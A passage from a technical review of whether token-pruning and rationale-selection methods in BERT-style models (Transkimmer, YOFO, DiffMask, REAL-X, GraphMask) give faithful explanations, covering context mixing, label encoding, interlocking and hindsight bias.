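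The example proves only that a word dropped at a later layer can still decide the prediction. In a trained transformer, attention to a given word may be close to zero, in which case dropping the word after one layer would be almost the same as deleting it from the input. How often this happens has to be measured.

### When exclusion is guaranteed

The older designs, in which one network selects words for another, do rule out this kind of influence. Jiang and colleagues write the reasoning in one line, where $X$ is the text, $Z$ the selected words and $y$ the prediction:

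$$P(y \mid X) = P(y \mid Z, X)\,P(Z \mid X) = P(y \mid Z)\,P(Z \mid X)$$

The second step provides the guarantee by removing $X$ from the first factor. YOFO lacks this step because it models $P(y, Z \mid X)$ directly.

The same guarantee can hold for a token that a pruner removes before the first layer, because no attention step uses that token. But the token's state must not reach the output by another route, and the choice of tokens must not itself carry the missing information, as it does when a selection encodes the answer. Transkimmer can give the guarantee for words that its first predictor drops, at least when it classifies whole texts. PoWER-BERT can't give it for any word, because it drops nothing that early. An explanation that lists the kept words should therefore also show which words were dropped before the first layer and which were dropped later, since only the first group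 is known to be excluded from the prediction.

### A review from which no word survives

Tokens that a model drops can still influence its prediction. In a review complaining that a film lacks thrills and humor, Transkimmer kept only the CLS token to the end. BERT starts CLS from the same vector whatever the text is, so everything that let the model tell this review from a favourable one must have come from tokens it later dropped.

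Guan and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They describe the words as being encoded in contextual hidden states and then gradually discarded. The articles and apostrophes were discarded "at the beginning", and if that means before the first layer, they are the only tokens in the review that were actually excluded from the prediction. The few key words that lasted longest may not explain the prediction by themselves, because their hidden states and that of CLS had already been through several rounds of attention, where they could take in information from the discarded words.

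In question answering, Transkimmer can't guarantee that a dropped token has no effect on the prediction, even if the token was dropped before the first layer, because the final classifier still scores its forwarded state alongside the others. In the published example, "In what country is Normandy located?", the answer tokens stayed in through all the layers, but the classifier still had to rank them above the dropped ones.

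### How much BERT's positions mix

Goyal and colleagues give two observations to support their premise that information diffuses between positions. First, the hidden states of different positions grow more similar from layer to layer, as measured by cosine similarity. Second, on short film reviews, predicting from a position other than CLS lowered accuracy by only 1.2% on average, from 92.43%.

The first observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two tokens can have similar vectors without having exchanged any information. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) points out that a transformer's hidden states tend to lie in a narrow range of directions, so even randomly chosen tokens have a cosine similarity close to 1. The second observation is harder to explain away. If the model can make its prediction from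 almost any position in the last layer, a pruner can safely keep almost any of them, and the word at the position it keeps tells us little about why the model made that prediction.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured mixing more directly. They passed 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, 21,723 tokens in all, through pre-trained BERT-base, and asked how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input token. If $x_i$ is the input embedding at position $i$ and $e_j^l$ the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $l$, the contribution of the one to the other is

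$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

In the two-layer model above, the state at "good" after the first layer responds to "good" with a strength of 4/3 and to each of the other two tokens with 1/3, so its own token contributes 67%. After the second layer, it contributes 50%. In BERT, where contributions are spread over dozens of tokens, the median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. A position's own token was always the largest single contributor through the first three layers, but by the sixth layer this was no longer true for 18% of tokens, and in the last two layers for 30%.

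Neighbouring words contributed most at every depth, so when "not" is dropped and the "good" beside it is kept, we should expect "good" to carry information about "not".

Brunner and colleagues also found that a hidden state can usually be traced back to the word at its position. They trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input embeddings, then picked the nearest token in the same sentence. This identified the right token for 93% of the tokens at the last layer. So we can still fairly call the state a pruner keeps "the one at *shine*", but we can infer little from this about how much of its content comes from "shine".

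These percentages may not apply to models that drop tokens. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change in a word, and removing the word is a large change. The model was also an ordinary BERT, not trained to prune tokens. A network trained with pruning might learn to pass information along sooner, or to predict without it.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), points towards weaker mixing. In each layer a position keeps a copy of its old state, through what is called the residual connection, and attention adds to it. Kobayashi and colleagues split the result of the attention step into a part from the position itself and a part from all the others, and compared the lengths of the two vectors:

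$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{from context} \rVert}{\lVert \text{from context} \rVert + \lVert \text{from itself} \rVert}$$

In the models they studied, this mixing ratio was considerably below 0.5, so each layer preserved more than it mixed.

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) reply in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that the part of a position's state a layer preserves already contains context mixed in by earlier layers. If each layer takes a fifth of a position's new state from its context, the original word's share falls to 80% after one layer and about 7% after twelve, ignoring any of the word that comes back from other positions.

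That can't explain the gap in the first layer, where the preserved part is still the pure word and Brunner and colleagues already measure its median share at 30.6%. Some of that gap must come from how the two measures combine contributions. Brunner and colleagues add the sizes of the separate contributions, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the contributions first and then take the size of the sum, so opposing influences cancel. In the first layer of the "not good" model, CLS receives −1 from "not" and 0.33 from "good", which counts as 1.33 by the first method and 0.67 by the second. How much a word leaves behind when a pruner drops it after one or two layers therefore depends partly on the definition, though neither measure puts it at zero.

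### Tracing a prediction back to the words

If positions mix, the attention a position receives in a middle layer isn't attention to a word. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) found that this matters as early as the second layer. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, with 96% accuracy. For 2,000 test sentences, they ranked the words by how far blanking out each one lowered the probability of the correct answer, then compared that ranking with the one given by CLS's attention. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third. It varied widely between sentences. PoWER-BERT and Learned Token Pruning also rely on attention in the middle layers, though not only on CLS's.

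In long texts, part of an attention score may also have no effect on the attention head's output. Each head in BERT-base outputs a weighted average of vectors that can vary in only 64 independent directions. Brunner and colleagues prove that with more than 65 tokens, one can therefore shift weight between tokens in infinitely many ways without changing the head's output. In BERT's middle layers, for instance, attention peaks on the token that separates sentences, but the peak disappears once they subtract the part with no effect.

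Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which follows the mixing back to the input. It averages each layer's attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all the layers:

$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

For the unpruned "not good" model, rollout attributes 50% of the final CLS to CLS itself and 25% to each word. These are the exact proportions of the mixing, but they don't show that "not" decided the answer, because rollout tracks only how much came from each position, not what that position contributed. On the six-layer transformer, rollout's rankings agreed with the blanking test at 0.71 by the last layer. However, rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, an assumption that Kobayashi and colleagues found to be wrong in practice.

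ALTI, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, replaces attention weights with measured contributions. It writes the attention step's output at each position as a sum of vectors, one from each token, and gives a token more credit the closer its vector is to the sum. In the first layer of the "not good" model, ALTI would credit "not" with all of CLS's new value, while rollout credits it with a sixth. ALTI then multiplies the layers together as rollout does. When Ferrando and colleagues deleted the top-ranked words from short film reviews given to BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.317 with ALTI's ranking and 0.074 with rollout's. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.044 with ALTI and 0.270 with rollout.

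Value zeroing, from Mohebbi and colleagues, is the method closest to what a pruner does. In self-attention, each position receives a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero in one layer, leaves all the attention weights unchanged, and measures how far another position's state moves by the end of that layer. The arithmetic inside the layer is the same as in Transkimmer's printed training formula, which doesn't rescale the remaining weights either. Value zeroing therefore measures how much the other positions' states would change in that layer if the token were dropped just before it. Those states would still contain what they received from the token in earlier layers.

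Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which one cue word settles the grammar, such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "pictures" requires "do". They hid the verb and had BERT choose between two forms. It chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after. Value zeroing showed that the hidden verb's position drew on the cue word, while raw attention picked out the cue words less well than random scores did. In a separate test, they trained small classifiers to read singular or plural from the hidden verb's state at each layer. In the fine-tuned model, this became markedly easier at layers 4 and 9, the same layers where value zeroing showed heavier use of the cue word.

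The agreement is much weaker over the whole network. Mohebbi and colleagues combined each method's scores by rollout and compared them with a blanking test like Abnar and Zuidema's. In the fine-tuned model, the correlation with the test was 0.31 for value zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI and −0.07 for plain attention. Attention rollout had reached 0.71 on the six-layer transformer, also on a task about grammatical number, so success on one small model did not carry over to BERT. These studies establish that words leave traces in other positions, but none reliably measures how much of a particular dropped word remains in a particular surviving token.

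Nearly all of these numbers come from BERT or smaller models and should not be applied to larger ones. Researchers still use the tools. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applies value zeroing layer by layer to trace how different cue words shape the representation of a target word. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses rollout on DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier. The model's attention is noisy in the early layers, focuses on the main object in the middle layers and shifts to parts of the background in the last layers. Rollout over all the layers accumulates the early noise, so the paper's method leaves out the early layers.

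The structural argument depends on which positions can pass information to which others, not on the model's size. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position receives information only from those before it, so information from a dropped word can remain only in later positions. The model predicts the next word from the last position, which can receive information from every earlier word.

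### The drop layer as a record of timing

A defender of pruning can accept all this and still argue that the order in which tokens are dropped is meaningful. On this view, the dropped word did have an influence, but the layer at which it was dropped still marks when the model no longer depended on its position.

If a pruned model drops "thin" at layer 6 and doesn't forward its state, no later computation reads that position, so any information from "thin" that affected the prediction must have moved to other positions by then. For that model and input, the drop layer is therefore the latest layer at which the information could have moved, which is useful for freeing memory or tracing a computation. But the information may have moved much earlier, and the pruner may have kept the position for a few more layers because the penalty for doing so was small.

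A pruner that drops a token at a later layer removes a position, which is not quite the same as a word. In ordinary BERT, a position's own token contributes a median of only 10.7% of its final state, so a position can be worth keeping for the information it has collected from its neighbours. Dropping the position removes that information too.

The layer at which a token is dropped also need not be where other positions stop gathering information from it. On CoLA, a dataset about whether sentences are grammatical, Transkimmer drops a large share of its tokens at layer 7. Guan and colleagues suggest that by this layer the model has processed enough context to determine which tokens to skip. On that reading, the drop layer marks when the small predictor could identify a token as dispensable, which might be well after the other positions had stopped using it.

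In the "not good" model, dropping "not" after the first layer preserved the label but moved CLS from −2 to −0.83, so the position was still contributing when it was dropped. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that a position had stopped contributing. A better test is to compare the full output with and without the drop. Value zeroing and the variant of DiffMask that masks hidden states make this kind of comparison on a model whose weights stay fixed. A pruner's timing would be more believable if it dropped words just after the layers where such tests show their influence fading.

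### Why input masks escape the objection

De Cao and colleagues' main variant of DiffMask avoids the problem by applying the mask to the input and rerunning the model from the first layer. No position in the rerun can receive information from a fully masked word, however strongly the layers mix positions. The choice of which words to mask could still leak information, because the probes made it using the whole text.

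In the "not good" model, suppose the replacement value is 0. Masking "not" changes the final value of CLS from −2 to +1, masking "good" changes it to −3, and masking both changes it to 0, which is neither positive nor negative. The smallest selection that preserves the answer "negative" is therefore "not", but the pruner's list contained only "good".

The guarantee applies only to the rerun. In the original pass, the model processed "good", and the word raised the result from −3 to −2. An input mask can therefore show that the selected words are enough for the model to reach the same answer, which the pruner's list could not. It does not show that "good" had no effect in the original pass.

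## When the choice of tokens gives away the answer

Suppose a selector reads a whole film review and passes a single token to a predictor, which must decide whether the review is positive. The selector keeps "the" if the review is positive and a full stop if it is negative. A predictor trained alongside this selector learns the code and is right every time. The predictor never receives words like "thin" or "shine", so the certification of exclusion holds. Sufficiency is perfect too, because the predictor needs only the kept token. But "the" has no bearing on the film's quality. It predicts the label only because the selector has already classified the review and encodes the result in its choice of token.

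Researchers call it encoding when the pattern of kept and dropped tokens carries information from the dropped words. In context mixing, the hidden states of the kept words carry that information instead. Masking words before the first layer stops context mixing from those words but not encoding.

### A digit recognized from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that joint training rewards such codes. The methods they examine train a selector and a predictor together to maximize

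$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the input with everything unselected masked out, and $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of features (tokens or pixels) kept. The objective rewards correct predictions and small selections, but it doesn't require the kept features to be informative in themselves.

Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are no more classes than features, the best solution keeps at most one feature. The selector computes the class and encodes it in which feature it keeps. The selection can also encode uncertainty, since a predictor could attach a different probability to each of the 2,048 possible selections from the invented twelve-token review.

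They demonstrated this on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X, one of the joint methods, kept one pixel per image and still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image.

Training a new model on the kept features does not reveal whether the choice of features encodes the label, because the new model can learn that code too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also warns that retrained evaluators can give high scores to explanations that encode the label in the locations of the removed features.

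Jethani and colleagues address this with EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on inputs in which each feature is kept or dropped by coin toss, so the pattern of missing features is unrelated to the label. In the film example, "the" would appear about equally often in the positive and negative reviews used for training, so such an evaluator would give "positive" a probability of about 0.5. On the digits, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4% under EVAL-X, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

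REAL-X applies the same idea to the explanation method itself. It trains the predictor on random selections, and the selector then has to find features that this predictor can use. Its digit selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X.

### A definition of encoding

A selector can also encode the answer in words that look relevant. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a review that begins "My day was terrible" and later calls the movie "not great". A selector could use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then keep "terrible" because it is more strongly negative. The predictor would then get the right answer from a word that describes the reviewer's day, not the movie.

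Their definition covers both this case and the code made of "the" and a full stop. Let $v$ be the set of positions kept, $a$ the words at those positions, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the selector keeps exactly those positions. An explanation encodes if, with more than zero probability, it produces a selection for which

$$y \not\perp\!\!\!\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

A selector encodes the label when learning whether it chose certain words changes the probability of the label, even after we know that the text has those words in those positions. In the film example, a review that contains "the" has a 0.5 chance of being positive, but the chance rises to 1 once we learn that the selector kept "the". A selector that always keeps the same positions cannot encode the label, because its choice carries no information.

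The label $y$ can be the true label or the model's own output. Puli and colleagues point out that the literature often fails to distinguish the two. To explain a model, we have to use its output as $y$.

They also ask which evaluations detect encoding. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to non-encoding explanations. A strong detector ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They use an example with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, to prove that EVAL-X is only a weak detector. If $c$ is 1, the label copies $a$ with 90% probability, and if $c$ is 0, it copies $b$ with 90% probability. A selector uses $c$ to keep whichever of $a$ and $b$ the label is likely to copy, but leaves out $c$ itself.

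An evaluator that knows only the value of $a$ can predict the label with a probability of 0.7, because half the time $a$ is the relevant coin and half the time it is irrelevant. The encoding selector's EVAL-X score, the average log-probability of the label, is therefore

$$0.9 \log 0.7 + 0.1 \log 0.3 \approx -0.44$$

A selector that always keeps $c$ does not encode, but it scores only $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, since $c$ alone gives no information about the label. EVAL-X gives the selector that encodes a higher score.

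STRIPE-X, the score that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for the information in the selection:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much $E_v$ reveals about $y$ once the kept values are known. For the coin selector, it is about 0.10. With $\alpha = 20$, the value they use in all their experiments, the score drops to about −2.48, well below −0.69. They prove that for any pair of explanations, one that encodes and one that does not, a large enough $\alpha$ ranks them correctly. In practice, both terms have to be estimated with trained models, and a poor estimate multiplied by 20 can give a low score to an explanation that does not encode.

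REAL-X failed this test. Puli and colleagues built images in which a colour on the left determined whether the upper or lower animal picture set the label, and allowed REAL-X to keep one of the four patches. For every image, it kept the relevant animal and left out the colour. A full explanation needs both patches, so the limit forced REAL-X to leave one out. REAL-X had done well when it could keep more: in Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, where the sign of one feature determined which others mattered, it kept that feature every time, while L2X kept it in 24% to 62% of cases.

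A fixed quota of tokens could create the same problem in text. In "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", a reader needs only "hollow" to judge the film, unless the next sentence says to reverse the adjectives. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 reviews of this form and asked it to list every word it had used to judge the film. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right. Llama 3's STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

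In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show how easily tokens chosen from real text can encode a model's predicted label without being detected. They picked tokens from movie reviews by how strongly each was associated with the predicted label, and used no other information from the model. They counted a method as detected if its accuracy fell by more than 10% under EVAL-X. Their method went undetected at every length from 10 to 100 tokens. Most reviews contain some words typical of positive reviews and some typical of negative ones, so anyone who knows the predicted label can find words to match it.

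### When selector and predictor lock together

A selector that encodes the answer in its choice of tokens does very well on its training objective, but its selection is useless as an explanation. Joint training can also get stuck on a solution that is poor even by its own objective. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. It happens because the predictor learns only from the tokens the selector shows it. If the selector starts with bad tokens, the predictor learns to use those and stays poor at using better ones, so training does not push the selector to switch.

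Their example has an informative sentence and an uninformative one. A predictor fitted to the informative sentence has a loss of 1 on it and 20 on the other. A predictor fitted to the uninformative sentence has a loss of 2 on that sentence and 10 on the informative one. If these are the only two predictors available and the selector picks the informative sentence with probability $\pi$, the lowest expected loss is

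$$\min(20 - 19\pi,\; 2 + 8\pi)$$

This is 2 when the selector always picks the uninformative sentence and 1 when it always picks the informative one, but it rises to about 7.3 in between, at $\pi = 2/3$. If training starts with the selector always picking the uninformative sentence and only lowers this value, the selector will never reach the better solution.

The same reasoning gives the general result. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the selector's probabilities. The minimum of many linear functions is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. Yu and colleagues prove that the selector's objective is concave, so the selector can get trapped at the corners of its probability space.

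They also produced interlocking on purpose. In a dataset of beer reviews, the first sentence is usually about appearance, so it seldom helps to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). They trained a predictor on first sentences alone for 20 passes through the data, then trained it jointly with a selector in the standard way. The selector kept the first sentence in 100% of test reviews, although human annotators had marked evidence there in only 0.2%. Accuracy was still 75.6%. Encoding can't explain that accuracy, because the selector made the same choice whatever the rating. The accuracy must come from the words in the first sentence or from one label being more common than the other.

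In a second experiment, they put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, matched to the label 75% of the time. For palate, the standard selector again kept the first sentence every time, with 80.0% accuracy. Here the punctuation mark predicts the label whether or not the selector keeps it. A kept full stop may therefore be a code invented in training or a flaw in the dataset that the model has learned to exploit, and we can't tell which from the list of kept tokens alone.

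Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text through soft attention weights. The selector learns from this second predictor, with a penalty when the two predictors disagree. In the punctuation experiment, A2R reduced the share of first sentences kept from 100% to 22%. After the 20 passes on first sentences, however, it still kept the first sentence in 97% of reviews. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) notes that A2R cannot guarantee that training completely avoids interlocking.

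Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, train the selector and the predictor separately. They freeze each candidate selector, train a new predictor for it from scratch, and score the pair. A genetic algorithm then combines and mutates the best selectors. No selector is scored with a predictor that was trained on another selector's bad choices. But the procedure still allows encoding. If the selector picks only "the" or a full stop, a new predictor trained on its output would learn the code, and the pair would score very well with one token per review. REAL-X should also avoid interlocking, since its predictor is trained on random selections and does not adapt to any one selector.

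### What YOFO's loss leaves open

Jiang and colleagues claim that YOFO does not suffer from interlocking, because it reads the full text and does not rely heavily on the rationale to predict. This makes sense because all tokens stay for nine layers by default, so a poor selection can't prevent the model from learning about the rest of the text. Jiang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a predictor first trained on opening sentences, and YOFO was largely unaffected.

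The same design weakens the link between the prediction and the rationale. Suppose CLS already holds the answer after nine layers, and the last three layers can pass it on unchanged. The task loss is then the same whichever tokens YOFO keeps, and only the quota and the contiguity penalty still affect the choice. In a beer review of 126 tokens with a quota of 16, there are 111 possible unbroken runs. The penalty counts two switches between keeping and dropping for a run in the middle of the text, but only one for a run at either end. The loss would then be lowest for the first or last 16 tokens of every review, whatever its content.

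This argument is inferred from the training objective. It describes an extreme case in which CLS holds the complete answer after nine layers, and training may never get that far. If the kept positions still improve the prediction slightly, the task loss can guide the selection. The predictor that chooses tokens also uses hidden states shaped by the task, so it may pick out relevant words even when the loss only weakly favors keeping them.

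Some of Jiang and colleagues' results fit the argument. They tried many schedules for dropping tokens and compared the kept tokens with those that people had marked as evidence about a beer's appearance. When the number of tokens declined linearly from layer 9 to layer 12, validation accuracy was 90.1%, the highest of any schedule and equal to an ordinary BERT's. But this schedule's tokens overlapped least with the human selections, with an F1 score of 42.2. A logarithmic decline between layers 3 and 6 gave a lower accuracy of 88.0% but an F1 of 81.1. A model can evidently predict very well while keeping tokens that people would not choose. This doesn't prove those tokens are arbitrary, since the model may have used words that the annotators ignored.

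Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor selections at late layers to hidden states becoming too similar for the model to distinguish the important ones. This is compatible with the argument about the loss, because nearly interchangeable positions will give nearly the same loss. They also show what remains of one review when the model drops tokens at different layers. At layer 9, the model kept "pours a hazy orange" and some of the praise that follows. At layer 10, it kept mainly the dates and bottle size at the start of the review, as we would expect if selection favored the edges of the text, though this is only one review.

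The default version of YOFO is evidence against the extreme case. It drops tokens in one step after layer 9, yet the tokens it keeps overlap well with those humans selected, with F1 scores of 79 to 91 across three aspects of beer. A preference for the ends of the text would not explain the good results on aroma and palate, though it could help with appearance, which reviewers tend to mention first. Something in training is leading the model to keep relevant words. To test directly how tightly the loss determines which tokens are kept, one could train YOFO several times from different random starts and see whether equally accurate models keep the same tokens. One could also swap the kept tokens for others after layer 9 and measure how much the output changes.

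### Does freezing the model close the channel?

DiffMask leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model can't learn that "the" stands for "positive". A selector could use such a code only by finding one the model already responds to.

But freezing the model doesn't prevent a selector from using meaningful words as a code for the answer. An ordinary sentiment model probably treats "terrible" as negative without any training on a code. DiffMask's probes choose which tokens to keep by reading the model's hidden states, which in later layers may already contain the answer. A probe could then keep "terrible" because the model has judged the review negative on other grounds. The rerun would give the same output, and the mask would meet its objective. This concern is realistic, because REAL-X still encoded answers in its selections even though its predictor doesn't learn from them either.

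The vector that replaces masked tokens could also leak information about the answer, because DiffMask trains it together with the probes. De Cao and colleagues use one vector for the whole dataset, so it can't adapt to each sentence, but it could still supply a default answer.

Suppose an input made up entirely of replacement vectors leads a two-class model to give "positive" a probability of 0.60. For a review that the model originally rated 0.99 positive, masking every token produces a divergence of

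$$0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{0.60} + 0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{0.40} \approx 0.46$$

which is within the limit of 0.5 that De Cao and colleagues set for sentiment. For a review that the model rated 0.99 negative, the divergence is about 0.86, so the probes must keep something. An empty selection would then mean "positive". The objective rewards this, because it asks for as few tokens as possible. Jethani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their joint methods, which encoded some of the digits 1 and 7 by keeping few pixels or none. Whether DiffMask does the same in practice is a separate question, and one can begin to check by giving the frozen model nothing but replacement vectors and looking at its output.

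Jethani and colleagues also object that a frozen predictor may be unreliable on masked inputs because they differ from its training data. Training the replacement vector may help, but DiffMask trains it to preserve the model's output with few tokens, not to make the input look natural. An evaluator trained on random masks to reproduce the frozen model's outputs would be a more independent check. It would detect a code that depended on DiffMask's own replacement vector, though it could still miss a code made of words like "terrible".

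## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Nobody can directly observe how a trained BERT reaches a prediction, so researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness. These measures rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions drawn from them can vary between tasks and models. A more direct approach is to test an explanation method on a model whose procedure is known.

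To know the right answer in advance, researchers can train a small model on a task that can be solved in only one way, or plant a simple rule in a real dataset and confirm that the model learned it. *Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable code into a transformer, so the procedure is known exactly, although compiled models are less realistic than trained ones. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses grammar. A verb must agree with its subject, so an explanation should pick out the subject. This is a weaker guarantee, because a model might choose the right verb form based on some other word.

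### Counting eights and ones

De Cao and colleagues tested DiffMask, their method for masking a frozen model's inputs, on the digit-counting task from the first section. Each example has a sequence of up to ten digits and a query of two digits, $\langle n, m\rangle$. The model must predict whether $n$ occurs more often than $m$. Each digit in the sequence has a 50% chance of being one of the two in the query. They generated 10,000 examples, far too few for a model to succeed by memorizing the more than $10^{10}$ possible sequences.

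The model works in two steps. First, a small feed-forward network combines each digit $x_i$ with the query and outputs a hidden state of just two numbers:

$$h_i = \text{FFNN}([n;\, m;\, x_i])$$

These states then go through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence from left to right and updates a running summary. A linear classifier predicts the answer from the final summary and is right more than 99% of the time.

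The first step handles each digit separately, so it can't count. De Cao and colleagues designed it this way so they could work out which hidden states matter. They plotted the two numbers for each digit and found that a straight line separates the digits in the query from the rest. They concluded that the first step filters the digits and the GRU counts the relevant ones. A faithful explanation should therefore divide the credit equally among the hidden states at digits that match the query.

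This standard is partly an inference, because neither the plot nor the accuracy proves that every matching digit has exactly the same weight. The plot shows only that the GRU could easily ignore the other digits, and the accuracy shows only that it counts correctly.

To compare a method's credit $q$ with the true credit $p$, De Cao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}[p \,\|\, a] + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}[q \,\|\, a], \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

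The divergence is 0 when a method's assignment of credit matches the correct one, and it is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose the query is $\langle 8, 1\rangle$ and the sequence is 8 3 1 8 5. The two 8s and the 1 should each get a third of the credit. A method that gives all the credit to one 8 has a divergence of 0.32.

For hidden states, DiffMask's average divergence was 0.00, and the other methods' averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.27. De Cao and colleagues describe the results for the input digits but don't score them. When DiffMask used only the embeddings, which contain nothing about the query, it gave every digit equal credit. When it also used the hidden states, it gave equal credit to the digits in the query and none to the rest.

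### Hindsight bias

Exact search, which looks for the smallest set of inputs that preserves the model's answer, was one of the methods that did badly. It shows the hindsight bias described in the first section: it keeps a single 8, and it can discard the other digits only because it already has the answer. A more thorough search can't fix this, because the single 8 is the smallest set that preserves the answer.

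The same thing happens with real text. On the question about where the Broncos practised, exact search kept essentially only the answer and discarded even the question. A model that receives only "Stanford University" will select those words as its answer, but it would need the question to choose them from the full passage.

DiffMask is meant to avoid this by using one set of probes for the whole dataset, which score tokens from the hidden states at a given depth. In the counting task, those hidden states come before any counting, so they contain no information about whether the 8s outnumber the 1s. A rule that kept only the 8s would give the wrong answer whenever a sequence had more 1s. A probe also can't keep just one 8, because every 8 in a sequence has the same embedding and hidden state and so gets the same score. The architecture therefore rules out the mistake that exact search makes.

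Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) tested this idea more directly in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*. Their method, GraphMask, masks connections in a graph network, which passes messages between linked points. In their version of the counting task, 6 to 12 coloured edges lead to a central point, and the network must predict whether one colour is more common than another. The network was right every time, so GraphMask should keep the edges of the two colours being compared and drop all others.

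GraphMask normally trains one masking function across the dataset. The experiment compared this with a version that optimizes a separate mask for each example. The separate masks found only 26.2% of the edges that mattered, while the shared function found all of them. The table gives the results of both counting experiments. F1 measures the overlap between the kept edges and those that matter.

| Method | Digits: divergence from the truth (lower is better) | Edges: F1 (higher is better) |
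|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.27 | 28.6 |
| Integrated gradients, which sums gradients between a blank input and the real one | 0.27 | 90.8 |
| Information bottleneck, which adds noise to hidden states | 0.18 | 52.6 |
| GraphMask, separate mask for each example | not tested | 41.2 |
| DiffMask (digits) or GraphMask (edges), shared masking function | 0.00 | 99.4 |

The large gap between the two forms of GraphMask is good evidence that the shared function prevents hindsight bias on this task. However, the separate masks also didn't use hidden states, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from sharing and how much from restricting the information available. Integrated gradients did as badly as exact search on digits but well on edges, where Schlichtkrull and colleagues first converted its scores to yes-or-no decisions using a threshold tuned on validation data. Its results may therefore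 depend on how it was scored.

Hindsight bias can also distort in which layer information appears to matter. Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask to a three-layer graph network for question answering. With separate masks, 91.0% of the retained edges were in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom layer. But removing all edges in the bottom layer reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. With the shared function, 51.6% of the retained edges were in the bottom layer, which fits the removal test much better.

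The protection should weaken in BERT's upper layers, where the hidden states may already contain the answer. A probe that uses those states could discard tokens based on the answer, just as an exact search can.

### Matching an exact search

De Cao and colleagues also compared DiffMask with exact search on a one-layer GRU, using film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). There are more than 33 million ways to select words from a 25-word sentence, so they used only sentences of up to 25 words, about 54% of the data. They also turned off the conditioning on hidden states and optimized a separate mask for each sentence.

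When compared with the exact solutions, DiffMask's Hard Concrete masks had a token F1 of 81. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, scored 75 according to the paper's text and 73.57 according to its table. The two methods kept similar numbers of tokens, but DiffMask found an optimal solution for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE.

This experiment tests the optimizer, and shows that the Hard Concrete relaxation solves the masking problem better than REINFORCE does, though it still misses the optimum for two thirds of short sentences. It doesn't test faithfulness, because it scores methods against exact search, which kept a single 8 in the counting task. A method with a perfect score would reproduce the hindsight bias of exact search. The version tested also lacked the part of DiffMask that is supposed to prevent that bias.

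### Planting a shortcut in real text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a way to test explanations on ordinary classifiers and mostly real text. They add an artificial rule, or shortcut, to a dataset and check whether an explanation method finds the tokens that the rule uses. They tried three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** the presence of "#0" or "#1" determines the label.
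- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
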